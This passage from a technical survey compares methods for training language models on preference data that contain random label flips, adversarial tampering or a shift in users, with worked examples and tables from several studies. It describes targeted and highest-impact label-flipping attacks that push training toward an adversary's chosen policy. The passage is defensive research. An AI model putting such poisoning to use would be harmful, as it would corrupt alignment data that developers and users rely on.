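- **DRO without assumptions** gives every comparison a margin of zero. Its ambiguity set includes a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. No Bradley-Terry model can fit this cycle better than by calling every comparison a tie.
- **DRO restricted to Bradley-Terry distributions** excludes the cycle. In every distribution still allowed, A beats C at least 90% of the time, and A beats B and B beats C at least 70% of the time, so even the most pessimistic choice ranks the three correctly.

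The restriction helps only if the assumption is true. If people's preferences do form a cycle, the restricted method treats honest labels as tampering.

This result partly contradicts the view of Blanchet and colleagues that DRO and robust statistics are opposites. The two methods do treat a high-loss pair in opposite ways without assumptions about the clean data. Chan and colleagues show that this opposition comes from the missing assumptions and can disappear while DRO keeps its worst-case objective.

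Researchers still disagree about which objective suits contaminated data. Chan and colleagues regard the min-min objective, which Blanchet and colleagues favour, as the opposite of a robust one. In their view, its defenders justify it by its resemblance to established procedures, without deriving its protection from first principles. The worst-case objective has the clearer guarantee, but the table of single comparisons above shows that it can fit a clean preference less well than plain DPO. DRO is not a method for identifying bad labels under either objective.

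### From noise or corruption to distribution shift

Corrections for noise and corruption are designed to recover the preferences of the population that supplied the labels. Even when they do so perfectly, their guarantees don't extend to a different population. Suppose the original annotators prefer a response 80% of the time and future users prefer it either 80% or 55% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate of future users' preference, which must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

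If future users differ from the original population by a total-variation distance of r, and the model's margins lie between −B and B, the average loss rises by at most rB. In case (c), r is 0.25 and the margin is 1.39, so the loss can rise by at most 0.35. It rises by the full 0.35, from 0.50 to 0.85.

Correcting the noise can increase the loss after a shift. If random flips have lowered the recorded rate to 68% and future users have a rate of 55%, the loss is 0.72 for plain DPO and 0.85 for rDPO. If future users have a rate of 90% instead, the loss is 0.46 for plain DPO and 0.36 for rDPO. Plain DPO does better in the first case only because the noise happened to move the recorded rate in the same direction as the shift in users.

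| Guarantee proved for | Threat in the data | Does it carry over? | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber or strong contamination | Random flips, even or uneven | Holds | A floor remains, and α must be at least the average flip rate, with some slack under strong contamination |
| Symmetric noise (rDPO) | Adversarial labels on top of random flips | Holds in weaker form | With full coverage, a floor of order cα |
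| Symmetric noise (rDPO) | Adversarial labels without random flips | Holds in weaker form | Bounded parameters and a further error from the unnecessary correction |
| Symmetric noise (rDPO) | Adversarial responses | Fails | Nothing, unless someone limits the size of the feature differences |
| Distribution shift (DRO) | Random flips or Huber contamination | Holds in weaker form | A limit on the clean loss if the set is large enough, but the solution may be far from the clean one |
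| Distribution shift (KL set) | Strong contamination | Fails | Nothing for kinds of pairs that the adversary deleted |
| Noise or corruption | Distribution shift | Fails | Good performance on the original population only |

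## Which methods fail because they assume the wrong threat?

A method can work in practice against a threat that its guarantee does not cover. Whether it does depends largely on how it treats pairs whose labels have low probability under the model, because the methods differ most in how they handle those pairs.

Suppose a short reply beats a detailed one in 90 of 100 recorded comparisons, and a model has learned this rate. Each label for the short reply then has a loss of 0.11, and each label for the detailed reply has a loss of 2.30. The ten surprising labels could have several causes:

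- Annotators made mistakes, or someone tampered with the labels, and the short reply should have won every time. The model should learn a rate of 100%.
- The comparisons are hard, and careful people choose the detailed reply one time in ten. The model should learn 90%.
- A minority of annotators always prefer detail, and such people will make up a quarter of future users. The model should learn 75%.

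Trimming the worst-fitting tenth of the labels gives 100%, plain DPO gives 90%, and DRO with a KL ambiguity set of radius 0.09 gives 75%. Each method is right in only one case, though the recorded labels are the same in every case.

### Dr. DPO gives more weight to easy pairs

A method's name does not always indicate how it treats surprising pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". They wanted to resist flipped labels without estimating a flip rate, which rDPO requires. Dr. DPO has one extra setting, β′, and takes one extra line of code. Its loss is almost a mirror image of KLDPO's:

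Dr. DPO: −β′ log E[e^(−loss/β′)]

KLDPO: λ log E[e^(loss/λ)]

Dr. DPO therefore weights each pair in proportion to e^(−loss/β′), so pairs with a higher loss get less weight. In the earlier dataset, where 20% of the pairs have a loss of 2.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.2, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 lowers the high-loss pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to 4%. KLDPO with λ = 1 raises it to 60%.

DRO maximizes the loss over nearby distributions. Wu and colleagues instead maximize the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, so they select a distribution on which the model already does well. This is the optimistic min-min objective of robust statistics. DPO-PRO, by Kim and colleagues, uses a true worst case.

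Wu and colleagues give an example with two pairs, whose log-likelihoods are −0.1 and −1.0, and the second pair is mislabeled. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2.0 and 0.0, and the weighted total rises from −1.1 to −0.2. They call this weighting a worst-case distribution, but the worst case would put all the weight on the second pair and lower the total to −2.0.

The Dr. DPO paper also states a theorem that the loss on a nearby "ideal" distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. This can't hold for every nearby distribution. The training distribution is one of them, and in the 20% example its average loss is 0.56, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.38. The bound does hold for the distribution that Dr. DPO selects, where the average loss is 0.27, so it is useful only if the selected weights happen to favour the correct labels.

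The weights multiply the usual gradient weight σ(−z). Because e^(−loss) equals σ(z), the products are simple when β′ and λ are 1. The table omits a scaling factor that is the same for every pair:

| Margin z | Plain DPO, σ(−z) | Dr. DPO, σ(z)σ(−z) | KLDPO, e^(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 54.6 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

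Under Dr. DPO, a pair has the most influence when the model has no clear preference between its two responses. It has equally little influence when the model's strong preference contradicts the label as when it matches the label.

### What the weights do to correct labels

The same weights change what a model learns from accurate data. Suppose the data are unlimited and the model can fit each comparison separately. If plain DPO would learn the margin z₀, minimizing the two losses gives

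KLDPO margin = z₀ · λ/(λ + 1)

Dr. DPO margin = z₀ · β′/(β′ − 1), if β′ is above 1

Dr. DPO stretches every margin, whereas KLDPO shrinks it. At β′ = 1, the default Wu and colleagues recommend, the Dr. DPO margin has no finite value. The method then maximizes the average of σ(z) over the recorded labels, which for a response with a recorded win rate of p′ is p′σ(z) + (1 − p′)(1 − σ(z)). This average is linear in σ(z), so its maximum is at 0 or 1. Dr. DPO therefore learns that the response preferred in most of the labels always wins, and it treats every label favoring the other response as an error.

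In the three cases used throughout, the learned win rates would be:

| Case | Recorded rate | Rate to aim for | KLDPO, λ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Random flips | 68% | 80% | 59% | 82% | 100% |
| (b) Reversed topic | 20% | 80% | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| (b) Other topics | 80% | 80% | 67% | 94% | 100% |
| (c) Shift | 80% | 55% | 67% | 94% | 100% |

Stretching the margins helps in case (a) because random flips had shrunk them. On the reversed topic and under shift, stretching leaves the model further from its target than plain DPO does, while KLDPO brings it closer. On the untouched topics, plain DPO matches the target exactly and both alternatives miss it.

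### The original results, and how later papers classify the method

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on the threat for which they designed it. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, reversed up to 40% of the labels at random, and measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs as labelled:

| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
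| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

The best value of β′ fell as the noise increased, which makes sense because a smaller β′ discounts surprising pairs more heavily. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain they saw without added label flips to errors already in the dialogues.

The evaluation also used GPT-4 to compare the model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 54% with no labels flipped to 49% with 40% flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 57% to 62%. Random errors should not improve a model, so part of that rise probably isn't due to noise resistance.

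Later papers disagree about where Dr. DPO belongs. Xu and colleagues, who designed WDPO and KLDPO, say it applies distributional robustness to noise and corruption but does not address distribution shift. Jian and Yang list it under preference shifts in their overview of methods, although their text says it targets noise. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) groups it with min-max methods for both noise and shift. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it distributionally robust reweighting, yet derives weights that grow with the model's agreement with the label. Yang, Xu and Lai call it a soft minimum and distinguish it from worst-case risk. The formula supports this last reading, since Dr. DPO is an outlier-resistant method for noise and has more in common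 with trimming than with KLDPO.

### One dataset, three ways to flip 30% of the labels

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai compared most of these methods on the same data. They trained a log-linear policy with 384 features on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data, which come from Reddit. They then reversed 30% of the labels, a rate that they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. The flips were of three kinds:

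- **Random:** chance picks the pairs.
- **Highest-impact:** the adversary picks the pairs whose flips shift the gradient most.
- **Targeted:** the adversary picks pairs whose flips together push training towards a policy of its choice.

The scores below are KL divergences from the policy that plain DPO learns from the original labels, so lower is closer. rDPO received the true flip rate and Trim-K the true number of flips. Two rows add a penalty that pulls the policy towards its starting point:

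| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with pull | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

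rDPO has the best score under random flips and the worst under targeted ones. It had the correct flip rate each time, so a wrong rate cannot explain the failure. As in case (b), it magnified a lead that the adversary had created. Under the targeted attack, rDPO and Dr. DPO ended 54 to 58 units from the clean policy in parameter distance. The adversary's own target was only 40.3 units away, and plain DPO ended at 30.7.

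Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO under all three kinds of flip. The researchers explain that as a policy fits the flipped labels, the correct comparisons that contradict them become surprising, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight. Its performance should therefore depend on how common the flips are. Jian and Yang found such a pattern when they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps. Dr. DPO performed well at low flip rates, but TPO overtook it at higher ones.

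Wu and colleagues found Dr. DPO more accurate than both DPO and rDPO, which seems to contradict the result for random flips. The two studies used different measures, and KL divergence, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the margins. But stretched margins cannot be the whole explanation, because they should also have moved Dr. DPO away from the clean policy when there were no flips. The calculation above is only a rough guide to how a log-linear policy behaves, because such a policy can't fit each comparison separately.

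Trim-K got its best score on a test that favoured it. In the highest-impact attack, the adversary and the defence rank pairs by the same measure, so Trim-K removed every flipped pair. The remaining 0.018 comes from the lost data, and Trim-K scores the same when it removes 30% of a clean dataset.

Under the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. It discarded about 20,200 flipped labels and 27,800 correct ones, so the flipped share of the data fell only from 30% to 25%. The resulting policy was further from the clean policy than plain DPO's was, so the discarded correct labels had probably been counteracting the attack.

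It still mattered which pairs were removed. When the researchers kept the pull towards the starting point but removed pairs at random instead of by score, the result was worse by 0.028 under the highest-impact attack and by 0.009 under the targeted one. With random flips or clean labels, random removal did slightly better than removal by score.

### Why WDPO and KLDPO hardly react to the attacks

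WDPO and KLDPO score between 0.089 and 0.107 in every column, including the one without flips. They have the two best scores in the table under the targeted attack, but the narrow range suggests that they barely change the starting policy. A method that identified flipped labels should come much closer to the clean policy when no labels are flipped.

The distances support this reading. The adversary's target was the clean policy reflected through the starting policy. If the target is 40.3 units from the clean policy, the starting policy is half as far, about 20.2 units. For nearby policies, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the parameter distance. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K with the pull ended 21.2 units from the clean policy, with a divergence of 0.118. Scaling this to 20.2 units gives a divergence of about 0.11 for the starting policy, and the same calculation from other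 runs gives 0.10 to 0.14.

The starting policy, without the DPO step, would therefore score about 0.11 in every column. Under the targeted attack, that score would beat plain DPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and Trim-K by a wide margin and roughly match WDPO and KLDPO. However, the researchers had already trained the starting policy on the same training pairs with a logistic ranking loss.

WDPO and KLDPO change the policy so little because of the settings used. For this log-linear policy, WDPO's penalty is a multiple of the squared distance from the starting policy, and at the start of training it is ten times as strong as the pull in the second row of the table. KLDPO ran with λ = 0.05, which makes the weights react sharply to small differences in loss. All pairs start with a loss of 0.69 because every margin is zero. Once a pair's loss is 0.115 above the average, it gets ten times the normal weight,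 the maximum allowed. If a step lowers the loss on most pairs but raises it on a few, the extra weight on those few therefore strongly counteracts the step. The comparison used one setting for each method. A weaker penalty in WDPO or a larger λ in KLDPO would let the policy learn more from both correct and flipped labels.

Staying near the starting model is a reasonable response to a large attack, but it makes results worse when the attack is small. A separate test used 6,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and measured the divergence over only the two recorded responses. Adding a pull toward the starting model to plain DPO raised the divergence from 0.015 to 0.039 when targeted flips affected 5% of the labels, but lowered it from 0.120 to 0.072 when they affected 30%.

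The measure also favours some methods over others because it uses plain DPO on the original labels as the ideal. Those labels contain errors of their own, and DRO methods are deliberately designed to learn a different policy. The measure compares probabilities over 100 candidate replies to each prompt, but 98 of these are random replies, mostly from other Reddit threads, so a large divergence need not mean worse answers to the prompt.

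The researchers repeated the random flips ten times, but every other column uses a single set of flipped labels. They also tried a small non-linear policy with eight hidden units, but only for plain DPO and versions of Trim-K. Under targeted flips, the pattern was similar, with scores of 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the pull.

### Dr. DPO under distribution shift

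Yang, Xu and Lai did not test distribution shift, which Xu and colleagues designed WDPO and KLDPO to handle. Jian and Yang tested it on emotional texts and included Dr. DPO, which had the worst average rank of seven methods on both models. On Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO's accuracy was 83–86%, compared with 87–89% for plain DPO. But the gap between Dr. DPO and plain DPO was largest without any shift on both models, so the shift did not cause it.

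Yang, Tao and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained models on comparisons between safe and unsafe replies, then tested them on other safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one automated judge rated 41% of Llama-3-8B's replies unsafe after plain DPO, 6% after rDPO and 2% after Dr. DPO. rDPO and Dr. DPO already had much of this advantage on test data from the training distribution, where the figures were 27%, 7% and 4%.

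The two studies may disagree because they changed different things. The safety benchmarks use new prompts, but the safe reply is still correct. A method that exaggerates the preferences in its training data can do well there, especially since the measure does not penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. Jian and Yang's tests included changes in the preferences, as in case (c), where exaggerating the old preferences increases the error.

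## What can be done when two threats are present together?

A preference dataset can contain both random label flips and deliberate tampering, and the model trained on it may serve a different population of users. If random flips and tampering occur together, the achievable accuracy depends on which came first. If wrong labels and a shift in users occur together, a method has to discount surprising pairs that are mislabeled and emphasize those that reflect the new users, although the two kinds can look the same.

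### Why the order of flips and tampering matters

Suppose privacy software flips each label with probability η = 0.2, and an adversary can change a fraction α = 0.05 of the labels. An adversary who poses as an annotator and uses the software tampers before the flips. An adversary who edits the stored file, or bypasses the software and submits labels directly, tampers after them.

Take a response with a true win rate of 80%, which the adversary wants to lower. The developer applies the usual correction, subtracting 20 points from the recorded rate and multiplying by c = 1.67:

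| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Corrected estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, then flips | 75% | 65% | 75% | 5 points |
| Flips, then adversary | 68% | 63% | 71.7% | 8.3 points |

If the adversary acts before the random flips, the flips shrink its 5-point change to 3 points, and the correction restores it to 5. If the adversary acts after the flips, they don't shrink its change, so the correction enlarges it from 5 points to 8.3. The error floor is therefore α in the first case and cα in the second, where c is the factor by which the correction enlarges a change. At η = 0.4, c is 5 and the second floor is 25 points.

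No other correction can guarantee a smaller error. Random flips turn true win rates of 58.3% and 41.7% into 55% and 45%, and an adversary who then changes 5% of the labels can bring both to 50%, so any estimate is off by at least 8.3 points in one of the two cases. If the adversary acted before the flips, they could only bring the rates to 53.3% and 46.7%. The flips would then turn these into 52% and 48%, which are distinguishable with enough labels.

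A Huber adversary, who controls a random 5% of the labels, does less damage. In the example with a true rate of 80%, the largest downward errors are 4 points and 5.7 points.

### The floors for a whole policy

Zhou and colleagues' theorems on rDPO with a log-linear policy show the same gap when an adversary inspects the data and changes only labels. If the adversary changes a label after the random flips, rDPO's average gradient shifts c times as much as it would under plain DPO, but a change made before the flips has only the plain DPO effect on average.

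For more general policies, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, introduced an algorithm that handles both orders under Huber contamination of the labels. Weng and colleagues later proved lower floors for the same algorithm. With η = 0.2 and α = 0.05, and without constants or coverage factors, the floors are:

| Analysis | Adversary | Floor if the adversary acts first | Floor if flips come first |
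|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO, data cover every direction | Chooses which labels to change | α = 0.05 | cα = 0.08 |
| rDPO, general bound | Chooses which labels to change | √α = 0.22 | c√α = 0.37 |
| Square χPO, first analysis | Huber | √α = 0.22 | √(cα) = 0.29 |
| Square χPO, later analysis | Huber | α = 0.05 | cα = 0.08 |

The order of the tampering and the flips affects the floor but not the sampling error. If tampering occurs both before and after the flips, the total floor is the sum of the two floors. In the single comparison, 5% tampering at each stage produces an error of up to 13.3 points.

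Weng and colleagues argue that the last row has the best possible dependence on α, η and the number of pairs. They rely on lower bounds that Zhou and Zhang proved in 2024 for estimating a mean, a simpler problem in which the floors are also α and cα. This argument does not settle whether the factor for coverage and reward size could be smaller.

The same two lower bounds hold when a developer collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training. The adversary may then adapt its strategy to earlier rounds.

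### How Square χPO works

χ is the Greek letter chi, and the name refers to a chi-squared penalty that the method adds to DPO's KL penalty. Training has three parts:

1. **Implicit reward.** Let u be the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. DPO treats β log u as the response's reward, up to a constant. Square χPO uses β(u + log u).
2. **Predicted win rate.** Subtract the reward of response B from that of response A, cap the difference, and apply the logistic function to get P, the predicted probability that A wins.
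3. **Loss.** Record the label as +1 if A won and −1 if B won, then minimize the average of (2P − 1 − c · label)².

The extra u discourages large departures from the reference policy. To give one response a reward 10β higher than another whose probability stays the same, DPO has to multiply the first response's probability by about 22,000, while Square χPO has to multiply it by only about 9. This restraint is why the data need to cover only the target policy.

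The squared loss stays bounded, but the factor c raises its limit from 4 to (1 + c)², which is 7.1 at η = 0.2.

Suppose A wins 65% of the recorded comparisons. The average label is then 0.30, and multiplying by c gives 0.50, so the loss is lowest at P = 75%. This calculation requires η, but not α or the order in which the random flips and the adversary's changes occurred. rDPO doesn't need α or the order either. The order does affect how far the true rate could be from the estimate. With α = 0.05, the true rate lies between 70% and 80% if the adversary acted first, and between 66.7% and 83.3% if the flips came first.

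A developer who flips labels for privacy can avoid the larger error floor by instead giving the original labels to a trusted party, who randomizes the choice of policy. Zhou and colleagues prove in the Square χPO paper that privacy then does not multiply the error from corruption. It also increases the sampling error less, by a factor of about 4 instead of 20 at a privacy parameter of ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. But their algorithm has to draw a policy at random from the whole class, with higher probability for policies with lower loss, and they know of no efficient way to do this.

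### Tests of the two orders on a language model

Zhou and colleagues compared the two orders using GPT-2 large and 1,697 preference pairs about financial decisions, which GPT-4o had written. The cautious answer was always the preferred one. They trained with rDPO, made 10% of the labels wrong, and had Llama 3 70B compare the results with the model before preference training. These are the average win rates and standard deviations over five runs:

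| Flip rate | Tampering, then flips | Flips, then tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 38% | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The gap in the first row could easily be chance, but the gap in the second is more than three times its standard error. Without tampering, rDPO won 65.8% at the higher flip rate, so tampering lowered its win rate by about 1 point when it came before the flips and 7 points when it came after them.

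The simulated adversary picked pairs at random. When it acted first, later flips corrected some of its wrong labels, leaving 40% of labels wrong at the higher flip rate instead of 44%. The theory describes this effect, but an adversary that chose its pairs deliberately could do more harm.

In Weng and colleagues' test on real safety comparisons, with a 38% flip rate and no tampering, the squared loss had a win rate of 61.6%, within half a percentage point of the other two corrections. Using the squared loss as a precaution therefore seems to do little harm when only random flips are present.

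### DRO on data with wrong labels

DRO can amplify wrong labels because they often have high losses. *DORO* (2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained a small neural network in the ordinary way and with two kinds of DRO, one that minimized the average loss on the worst-fitting share of the data and one that used a chi-squared ambiguity set. They measured accuracy overall and in the worst of four groups defined by race or sex.

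On the original data, both kinds of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst group. Their accuracy jumped up and down during training while their loss fell steadily, so the optimizer was not causing the instability. The researchers then removed the 200 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained that model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records. On the remaining records, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training lost only a little accuracy, but DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

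The flipping test is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew the flipped labels were wrong. Some of the 1,000 removed records may have been correct but hard to predict.

Their remedy, also called DORO, sorts each batch by loss, drops the fraction α with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. The objective is

minimize over θ: the minimum over P′ of the worst-case loss in the ambiguity set around P′

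where P′ is any distribution left after removing a fraction α of the data. The inner minimum is optimistic about which data are clean, and the worst case is pessimistic about future users.

Suppose a batch has 80 majority pairs with a loss of 0.2 each, 15 minority pairs with a loss of 2.0 each, and 5 wrongly labeled pairs with a loss of 4.0 each. DRO on the fifth of the batch with the highest loss gives the wrongly labeled pairs a quarter of the weight. If DORO first drops the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, it removes all the wrongly labeled pairs, and minority pairs make up 15 of the 19 pairs in the highest-loss fifth of the rest.

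The method improved the accuracy of the worst group, in percent, on all three datasets tested:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO on the worst-fitting share | DORO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

All three are classification tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference data.

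### What the remedy costs a minority

DORO helps a minority only if the wrong labels have higher losses than the minority's correct ones. Return to the short reply that beats a detailed one in 90 of 100 recorded comparisons, where the other ten labels come from people who always prefer detail. Such people will make up a quarter of future users, so the model should learn 75%. Dropping the worst-fitting labels first and then applying DRO with a KL set of radius 0.09 gives:

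| Share dropped | Labels for the detailed reply that remain | Win rate learned for the short reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 of 100 | 75% |
| 5% | 5 of 95 | 83% |
| 10% | 0 of 90 | 100% |

Dropping 10% of the labels gives the minority less influence than it has under plain DPO, which would learn 90%. The DRO step cannot restore the dropped labels.

The CelebA experiments are consistent with this trade-off. As the researchers dropped a larger share of the data, the accuracy of the worst group rose and then fell, and it was highest at 0.5%. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so dropping 1% could remove the whole group. The researchers chose the settings using validation data with group labels, and they found no satisfactory way to choose them without those labels.

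DORO's guarantee also weakens for small groups. Let g be the smallest group's share of the clean data and M a limit on the root-mean-square loss. Then the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

3 · (DORO loss) and (3M/g) · √(α/(1 − α))

But a group with share g cannot have an average loss above M/√g, because its squared losses are part of the total. The second term is below this limit only if α is less than about g/9. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the bound is informative only if at most about 1% of the data are bad.

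Part of this problem is unavoidable, because the labels alone cannot separate a real minority from an adversary who controls the same share of the data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) also filters out poorly fitting observations during training, and any such filter risks either discarding the minority's data or keeping the adversary's.

### Building the ambiguity set around the clean data

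Li and colleagues separate the two threats in their formulation. An adversary first inspects the training data and replaces a fraction α of them. The population then shifts. The goal is to

minimize over θ: the maximum over Q with W(Q, C) ≤ r of the average loss under Q

C is the clean distribution, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance that data points move. The ambiguity set surrounds C, although the learner has only the contaminated sample.

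Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any such formulation. It should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data when there is no shift (r = 0), and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination (α = 0). Their own formulation passes both checks. DORO's objective also passes, since it reduces to trimming when r = 0 and to DRO when α = 0. Li and colleagues nevertheless think that ambiguity sets based on reweighting are a poor choice for contaminated data.

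The choice of centre also matters when labels are flipped at random. Suppose flips have lowered a true win rate of 80% to 68%, and the developer wants protection against a shift within a KL radius of 0.05. With the set centred on the recorded rate, DRO fits a win rate of 53%, which is almost a tie. It fits 66.5% if the developer first corrects for the flips and centres the set on 80%.

An adversary's changes have no such simple correction, so Li and colleagues use a robust estimator inside the training algorithm. For a linear reward model with the usual loss −log σ(θ·v), if the feature differences v can move but the labels stay fixed, the worst case has an exact form:

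worst-case loss = average clean loss + r‖θ‖

In a single comparison with v = 1, the penalty lowers the fitted win rate by r, so a radius of r = 0.1 reduces it from 80% to 70%. The algorithm must then minimize the penalized loss on clean data, which is unavailable. It alternates between updating θ and updating a weight for each pair. Each update of θ requires a weighted average of the clean feature vectors, which the algorithm estimates with a method that tolerates a fraction α of bad points.

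With d features and about d/α examples, apart from constants and logarithms, the solution's worst-case loss is within order

‖θ*‖ · s · √α

of the best possible value. Here θ* is the ideal parameter vector and s limits how widely the clean features vary in any direction. The factor √α is 0.1 at α = 1% and 0.22 at 5%, and more data do not reduce it. The developer has to supply α.

The proof requires the loss to be convex, to have a bounded slope, and to depend on the features only through θ·v. The loss of a linear reward model meets these conditions, so the theorem's guarantee against both threats can apply to it. The guarantee does not cover the second stage of RLHF or a neural network whose layers are all trained. The squared loss of Square χPO is also not convex in θ, so Square χPO's guarantee for flips and tampering cannot simply be combined with this theorem's guarantee for shift.

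## How can one tell which threat a preference dataset faces?

Choosing a defence requires evidence about the errors in the data, and many datasets lack it. Anthropic's dialogues have only one annotator per prompt, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, also has only one annotator per prompt. A developer can't tell from a single label whether it was flipped. A second label on the same pair lets the developer measure agreement, but very different problems can produce the same agreement rate.

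### What 82% agreement can mean

Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, and each label flips independently with probability η. Two labels on the pair agree if both are correct or both are flipped:

agreement = (1 − η)² + η²

If 82% of label pairs agree, η is 0.1, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

Agreement is also 82% if nobody makes mistakes but 90% of people prefer A and 10% prefer B, because two people chosen at random both prefer A with probability 0.81 and both prefer B with probability 0.01. A developer who mistook this disagreement for noise and ran rDPO with η = 0.1 would turn the 90% preference for A into 100%, losing the minority's preference.

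Asking the same person twice, or asking trusted annotators who make no errors, separates some of the possible causes:

| Cause | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with their earlier label | Two trusted annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flip at random | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| 10% of people always prefer the other response | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| Everyone wavers and picks the other response 10% of the time | 82% | 82% | 82% |
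| 36% of pairs are exact ties and the rest are clear | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% of annotators deliberately reverse every label | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| An intruder reverses all labels on 10% of pairs in the stored file | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, repeated labels match perfectly because the intruder changed both copies. Only comparing the file with the trusted labels, which disagree with it on 10% of pairs, reveals the tampering. The results in the last column also depend on the trusted annotators having the same range of tastes as everyone else. If they are all experts with similar tastes, an honest minority in the second row looks just like the saboteurs in the fifth.

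The gap between the first two columns measures stable differences between people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each annotator a personal probability q of choosing one response and defines the population's rate p as the average of q. An annotator repeats their own choice with probability ½ + 2(q − ½)², and two random annotators agree with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)². Averaging over annotators and subtracting gives

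self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 · variance of q

In the second row the variance is 0.09 and the gap is 18 points. The formula assumes that people answer afresh each time, so the gap is too large if they remember their first answer. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time also counts as having a different taste.

### How often people agree

People's agreement with their own earlier choices between chatbot responses can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them returned three days later, repeated 75 comparisons, and chose the same response 68% of the time. If all the changes came from random flips of fixed preferences, the flip rate η would be 0.2, although some changes may have been to "about the same". Agreement was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where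 it had been slight, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

A larger study, on a different kind of question, found a clear effect of difficulty. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons recurred over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient.

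People also often disagree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

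Agreement with a majority can overstate how much annotators agree with each other. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), individual labels matched the majority of three annotators 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness. But each person's label counts towards that majority, so the figure can't fall below 67%. The reported rates imply that, among items that had a majority, all three annotators agreed on only about 39% for harmlessness and 30% for helpfulness.

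### Taste, mistakes and missing opinions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why annotators disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and an ambiguous prompt was a factor in 20% and 22%. A disagreement could have several causes. Hallucinations and other errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Some annotators may have missed those errors, and others may have noticed them but thought them unimportant. Labelling mistakes therefore seem to explain a minority of the disagreements, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators.

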